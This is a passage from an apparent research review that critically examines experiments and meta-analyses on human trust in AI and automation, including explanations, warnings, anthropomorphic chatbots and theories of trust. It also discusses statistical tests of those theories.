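Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. The full reasoning trace led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that result to participants' limited knowledge,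 but participants in the other groups had the same background.

The groups are too small to show whether the gain in accuracy from 54% to 60% is real. Even if all 200 or so judgements in each group were independent, the confidence interval for the gain would be about −3 to 16 percentage points. The clearest result is that accuracy was low in every group, given that guessing would give 50%.

With language models, too, stated trust can change without a detectable change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in a language model's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the model less with the links (d = 0.44, with an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.79), but their measured reliance did not change significantly (p = 0.31). With so few people, the experiment could easily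 have missed a moderate change in reliance.

Trust ratings can still be useful. In an experiment from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave people an argument for its answer when their trust was low and an argument for another answer when their trust was high. Among people with low trust, the rate of rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) fell from 65% to 44%. The comparison group received no arguments, so the result doesn't show that matching arguments to people's trust works better than giving everyone the same argument.

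### Older findings that change

In Yu's data, transparency is associated with higher trust, with an effect size of 0.25 in experiments. With language models, information that reveals faults lowers trust. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or cards about the risks of language models, then showed everyone the same prepared conversations about health. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval of about 0.23 to 0.67 if the five groups were equal in size.

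Warning cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, so the content mattered, though reading and rating any series of warnings might also lower trust. The cards changed people's preference between a language model and a search engine for medical questions, but people preferred the language model for emotional companionship with or without the warnings.

Lower trust did not make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant. Participants who knew more about AI felt more confident about this after the cards than after the disclaimer, while those who don't enjoy demanding thought felt less confident. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether participants relied on the assistant more appropriately.

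The benefit of human-like design also looks weaker. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries each chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally with emojis, varied its response speed and showed warmth. The least human-like was neutral and factual. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives.

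People rated the first version as more human-like and wrote more to it (d = 0.25), but entrusted it with almost exactly the same number of points (d = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, the interval for the difference in points is −0.11 to 0.12. Even without the two doubtful comparisons, the older experiments that Xu and colleagues pooled show an average effect of human-like language of about 0.32, well outside that interval. The manipulation did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, which may be why their trust stayed the same.

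Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with a human-like design but no added warmth. The Japanese result goes against the pooled finding that anthropomorphism helps more in the East, although each version had only about 100 participants per country. A friendly manner might also matter more when people ask for medical or financial advice than when they discuss food.

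The effect of showing uncertainty has also become harder to summarise. Earlier research generally found that people rely less on a machine when its uncertainty is shown. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with a language model more often. Marking the uncertainty of relations within an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches to check the answer. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Citations can also raise trust even when they give an answer little support, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, although *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* finds that clickable sources help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

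### Older findings that still need testing

None of these experiments varied how often the assistant was right, so they can't show whether the modest effect of performance that Yu found for earlier AI holds for assistants. The closest evidence is about single answers and comes from an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which about 208 people made decisions with an AI's advice. On a scale of 1 to 7, they were 0.14 points more confident in their decisions when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and 0.25 points more confident when the AI was highly certain than when it wasn't. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. If the same holds for trust, sounding certain could increase trust in an assistant more than being correct does.

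People may not rely on a language model even when it is accurate. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study in which physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses, although the model outperformed them.

A test with current models would also have to account for how rarely they make errors. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong so there would be mistakes to catch. The best assistants of late 2026 get exam problems right far more often, so their users have less reason to stay alert and less practice at spotting mistakes.

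Little of the evidence on how trust changes during use covers months. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people's trust in a language model rose by 0.11 points on a 7-point scale with each turn of a writing session, while their belief in their own ability fell by 0.12. Lee and Moray suggested that people use a machine more the further their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. If so, both trends should increase reliance. At that rate, the gap would shift by more than two points in ten turns. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

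Trust may also come to vary by task instead of rising or falling overall. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their views of AI came to depend more on the context, a change that a single overall rating would miss.

Delegation is the least tested subject. In nearly all the experiments, people judge an answer in front of them, whereas the user of an assistant that works alone for hours has to decide what to hand over and how often to check. Sato and colleagues found that people with more trust in the performance of older automation looked at it less. Activity logs could help show whether the same is true of people supervising an assistant, if researchers also asked them about trust during the work.

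## What the pooled results mean for theories of trust

Theories of trust in machines usually predict which factors affect trust and in which direction, but not how strongly. Almost any positive correlation therefore supports them, and only a result near zero or a very uneven set of results counts against them.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a machine on its performance, process and purpose, and that trust based on several of these is more stable than trust based on only one. If they are right, measures of all three should correlate positively with trust.

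They also match their three bases to the beliefs in the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Ability corresponds to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose. Yu pooled results for these beliefs and for two related features of AI:

| Basis of trust | Closest factor in Yu's data | k | Participants | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Performance | 68 | 24,906 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
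| Performance | Perceived ability | 8 | 2,389 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Process | Transparency | 66 | 13,268 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Process | Perceived integrity | 12 | 2,623 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Purpose | Perceived benevolence | 6 | 759 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

All five correlations are positive, as the theory predicts. But only 6 of the 160 results concern purpose, so that part of the theory has had little testing.

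Benevolence is also an imperfect substitute for purpose. Yu's sample question is whether the AI acts in the user's best interests. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that the purpose questions in one trust scale cover only whether designers built the system for a specific task. An autonomous weapon could score highly on that scale without anyone thinking it benevolent.

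Transparency has a similar problem as a measure of process. In Lee and See's account, understanding how a machine works raises trust only if its method seems suited to the task. Revealing a poor method should lower trust, so the theory doesn't quite predict a positive average effect for transparency.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's model divides trust into dispositional, learned and situational layers. Situational trust depends on the task and setting. The dispositional layer includes culture, age, gender and personality, so if the model is right, all four should be related to trust.

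Yu's averages for age and gender are close to zero, and those for personality are only slightly larger. Agreeableness (0.10) and emotional stability (0.11) correlate significantly with trust. Extraversion also has a correlation of 0.11, but its interval just includes zero. Openness (0.04) and conscientiousness (−0.05) are not significant. A correlation of 0.11 explains about 1% of the variation in trust. Everett and colleagues write that extraverted, open and agreeable people tend to trust AI more readily, but these averages clearly support that only for agreeableness.

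General propensity to trust (0.25), attitude to AI (0.25) and attitude to technology (0.65) correlate more strongly with trust than broad personality traits do. This may be because broad traits affect trust only through narrower ones. *What's Driving Me* describes a model of trust in automated driving with three levels of traits: extraversion, neuroticism and self-esteem at the bottom, affinity for technology and trust in other people in the middle, and propensity to trust automation near the top. The model fitted the data well in two studies. If extraversion acted through three links of 0.5 each, its correlation with trust would be 0.5³, or about 0.13, so a trait could matter at every step and still have a weak average correlation with trust.

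A similar argument applies to propensity to trust, which Yu defines as a tendency to trust other people. Everett and colleagues report that this tendency correlates with the propensity to trust automation at about 0.45 in England, and less strongly in Germany and Singapore. If the propensity to trust automation correlates at 0.40 with trust in a particular AI, and the tendency to trust people affects trust in that AI only through the propensity to trust automation, then trust in people should correlate with trust in the AI at 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. This is between Yu's correlation of 0.25 and the 0.12 that remains after excluding studies whose questionnaire reliability Yu had to estimate.

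Culture may be the strongest part of the dispositional layer. Everett and colleagues cite a review of over 500 studies in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They warn that people in different countries may use rating scales differently, which could explain some of the gap.

The evidence on situational trust is thin. Yu pools only four results each for task complexity (0.04) and task uncertainty (0.00). The four uncertainty results are identical to two decimals, although chance alone should make correlations from samples averaging 189 people differ by about 0.07. An error or substituted values seem more likely than such close agreement. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected trust to vary with the kind of technology, partly because of Hoff and Bashir's model. They noted that earlier studies had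 not compared different kinds within one study.

The model is hard to refute because it is mainly a way of sorting factors. Attitude to technology, for example, has the highest correlation with trust of any human factor in Yu's data, but it would fit the model either in the dispositional layer, as a stable preference, or in the learned layer, as the result of years with particular devices.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

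In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity each contribute to trust, so all three should correlate with it. For AI they do, but the average correlation is much higher for ability (0.70) than for benevolence (0.27) or integrity (0.20). If the averages are independent, the interval for the difference between ability and benevolence is about 0.26 to 0.60, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

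*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled studies of trust between people at work. Hancock and colleagues, who compare its results with their own, report that trust correlated 0.67 with ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.67 with integrity. Ability therefore seems about as important for trust in AI as for trust between people, while benevolence and integrity seem much less important for trust in AI.

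The weak correlation between perceived benevolence and trust in AI is probably the clearest difference from trust in people in the pooled data. One plausible reason is that an AI has no intentions of its own in the usual sense, so users may not think much about whether it means well. The kinds of AI in the studies could also explain it. If nobody suspects a route planner of ill will, ratings of its benevolence will hardly vary, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with trust.

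Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems that supports this second explanation. Trust was more closely related to performance for some systems, such as Google Maps, and to morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. An average correlation for benevolence therefore depends on how many studies of each kind of system it includes. Everett and colleagues also cite a chatbot study in which perceived ability, benevolence and integrity reflected a single underlying factor. If that were generally true, Yu's correlations for the three should be more alike than they are.

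The separate correlations also don't show whether benevolence adds anything once people have judged an AI's ability. If r is the correlation between the two beliefs, the contribution of benevolence with ability held constant is

(0.27 − 0.70r)/(1 − r²).

This is 0.14 if r = 0.2, zero if r = 0.39, and −0.11 if r = 0.5. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory could therefore be right or wrong about benevolence in AI, depending on the value of r, which Yu's tables don't include.

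### Machines as social actors

According to another theory, usually called "computers are social actors", people apply social rules to machines even though they know machines are not people. Everett and colleagues mention evidence that people see personalities in computers and adjust their moral judgements to match those of AI characters in virtual reality. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

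Some philosophers object that trust requires goodwill or a response to commitments, so people can rely on a machine but not trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people may still treat machines as if they could be trusted. Both could be correct, because the philosophers are arguing about what trust is, while the theory is about how people behave.

The theory suggests that human-like cues should usually raise trust. Yu's average for anthropomorphism is positive, but much of that evidence concerns how human an AI seems to its users. Experiments that change only a robot's appearance find very little effect. The theory also suggests that people should trust machines that resemble them. Yu's correlation for similarity between user and AI is 0.46, but it comes from four results and has an interval from −0.32 to 1.25, so it is uninformative.

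The much larger result for social influence, 0.57, is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because it shows that people listen to other people, which the theory doesn't need to explain. Someone might try a new spreadsheet because people important to them think they should, without treating the spreadsheet as a social actor.

### The comparison with trust between people

If people treat machines as social actors, the factors behind trust in people should also predict trust in machines. In their 2023 meta-analysis of trust between people, Hancock and colleagues conclude from the experiments that reputation and closeness predict trust best. These were the only two of ten factors with significant effects (d = 0.37 for a good reputation and 0.22 for closeness).

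This ranking is based on statistical significance rather than effect size. The gender of the trusted person had a larger average effect (0.71) but a very wide interval. The experiments also supplied only 60 effect sizes, compared with 2,125 correlations, and the factors rank differently by correlation. Belonging to the same group correlates with trust at 0.57, transparency at 0.48 and reputation at 0.27. In the experiments, belonging to the same group had an effect of only 0.21, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, so the gap between surveys and experiments is not limited to research on machines.

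Reputation may matter for machines too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to alarms. Gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Yu's main table has no category for reputation, so there is no pooled figure to compare with the 0.37.

Hancock and colleagues suggest comparing automation with human subordinates, because it usually has a subservient role. Subordinates' performance has a correlation of 0.38 with their supervisors' trust, very close to the 0.36 Yu finds for AI in correlational studies. This is limited support for the comparison, because Yu corrects for unreliable questionnaires while the 0.38 appears to be uncorrected, and "performance" covers different things in the two meta-analyses. Yu's figure is also not far from the correlation for supervisors, which is 0.45.

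In 2000, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in humans and machines fairly by giving all participants the same partner. Participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them were told was another operator. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the controller's performance declined. But participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they seemed to others affected their decisions to hand over control only when they thought their partner was human.

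Researchers could test the social-actor theory more fully by varying the reputation, closeness or record of human and machine partners in the same way and comparing the effects. They would need to ask the same trust questions about both, and avoid questions about friendship or honesty that make little sense for a machine such as a pump controller.

### Interactions and change over time

Everett and colleagues propose six principles that are harder to test with pooled averages than any of these lists of factors. They argue that people infer trustworthiness from cues; that perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct; and that trust concerns morality as well as performance. They also argue that trust varies with the AI, the person and the person's motives.

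The claims about variation are often claims about interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose that transparency correlates with trust at 0.40 when an AI uses a good method and at −0.40 when it uses a bad one. If four-fifths of studies use a good AI, the average is

0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The average correlation in the example, 0.24, is very close to Yu's 0.26, although no individual study in the example has a true correlation near that value. High heterogeneity would suggest that something was wrong with the average, but it would not show what the problem was.

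Moderator tests can help test theories of trust if enough studies differ on the moderator. Everett and colleagues report that in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, performance predicted trust more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots. This fits the idea that people judge social machines on more than competence, but some of these comparisons may involve few studies. Gupta and Chauhan found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust in chatbots is weaker in more individualistic countries. Countries differ in many other ways, so individualism may not be the cause.

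Motives are even harder to study in a meta-analysis, because they can differ within one study and even within one person. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and that they are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A meta-analyst could estimate such an effect only if researchers had recorded what each participant stood to gain.

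Pooling studies that measure trust at different stages of use can also hide the changes that some theories predict. In Lee and See's theory, trust leads people to use a machine, and using it gives them evidence that changes their trust. For example, two operators might rate their trust at 5.1 and 4.9 out of 7, and use a machine only if their rating is at least 5. If the machine works well and each session of use adds 0.1, the first operator's rating reaches 6.1 after ten sessions. The second never sees the machine work and stays at 4.9. The difference between them grows from 0.2 to 1.2, so a study at the end would find a much larger effect of disposition than a study at the start. The average of the two effects would not accurately describe either stage.

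In some theories, the basis of trust also changes over time. Yu describes one by Lewicki and Bunker, in which trust between people starts with weighing gains and losses, then comes from knowing the other person well enough to predict them, and finally from identifying with them. Trust in machines may follow another order. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators had read what the automation was for, and their trust depended on faith at first and on predictability only later. A single average correlation between reliability and trust can't distinguish these theories, because they differ on when reliability matters.

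In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly treated trust as a steady state. Hancock and colleagues found the same in research on trust between people. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measure trust in automated driving repeatedly. Studies like this would let analysts pool rates of change instead of single ratings.

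### Testing a chain of causes

In many theories, one thing affects another through a third. For example, in the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, beliefs about another party's ability affect trust, and trust leads people to take risks such as relying on that party. Analysts can test part of this chain with a meta-analytic structural model. They pool the correlation between every pair of variables, draw the paths the theory allows, and check how well those paths reproduce the pooled correlations.

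Yu's figures provide two of the three correlations for such a test with AI. Perceived ability correlates with trust at 0.70, and trust as an attitude correlates with behaviour at 0.26. If ability affects behaviour only through trust, the correlation between ability and behaviour should be

0.70 × 0.26 = 0.18.

Suppose analysts pooled the missing correlation and found 0.30 instead. The model would then need a direct path from ability to behaviour of

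(0.30 − 0.70 × 0.26)/(1 − 0.70²) = 0.23,

and the path from trust to behaviour would shrink from 0.26 to 0.10. People would be relying on machines they thought capable largely regardless of how much they said they trusted them.

The test would be weak at present because the interval for the correlation between trust and behaviour runs from 0.04 to 0.48. The predicted correlation could therefore be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.34, so a result of 0.30 would not contradict the theory. More studies that record behaviour would narrow this range.

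Samaniego Cho and colleagues used a one-stage version of this approach for their model of AI acceptance. This version can also test whether a path changes with features of the studies, such as the type of AI. Their outcome was intention, so the model doesn't test the final step, from intention to reliance.

A structural model that fits well may still have the direction of causation wrong. If trust made people rate an AI as more able and also made them rely on it, the predicted correlation between ability and reliance would again be 0.18. Researchers disagree about causal direction in the literature on trust between people. Colquitt and colleagues treat job performance as a consequence of trust (r = 0.33), while Hancock and colleagues treat performance as a cause of it (r = 0.28).

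If experimenters assigned a machine's accuracy at random instead of asking users to rate its ability, they would settle the direction of the link between ability and trust, because users' trust can't change the assigned accuracy. The direction of the link between trust and reliance would remain uncertain, since people who rely on a machine more also see more of what it can do. To separate the two directions, researchers would need to measure trust and reliance repeatedly and, in some sessions, decide for participants whether they use the machine.
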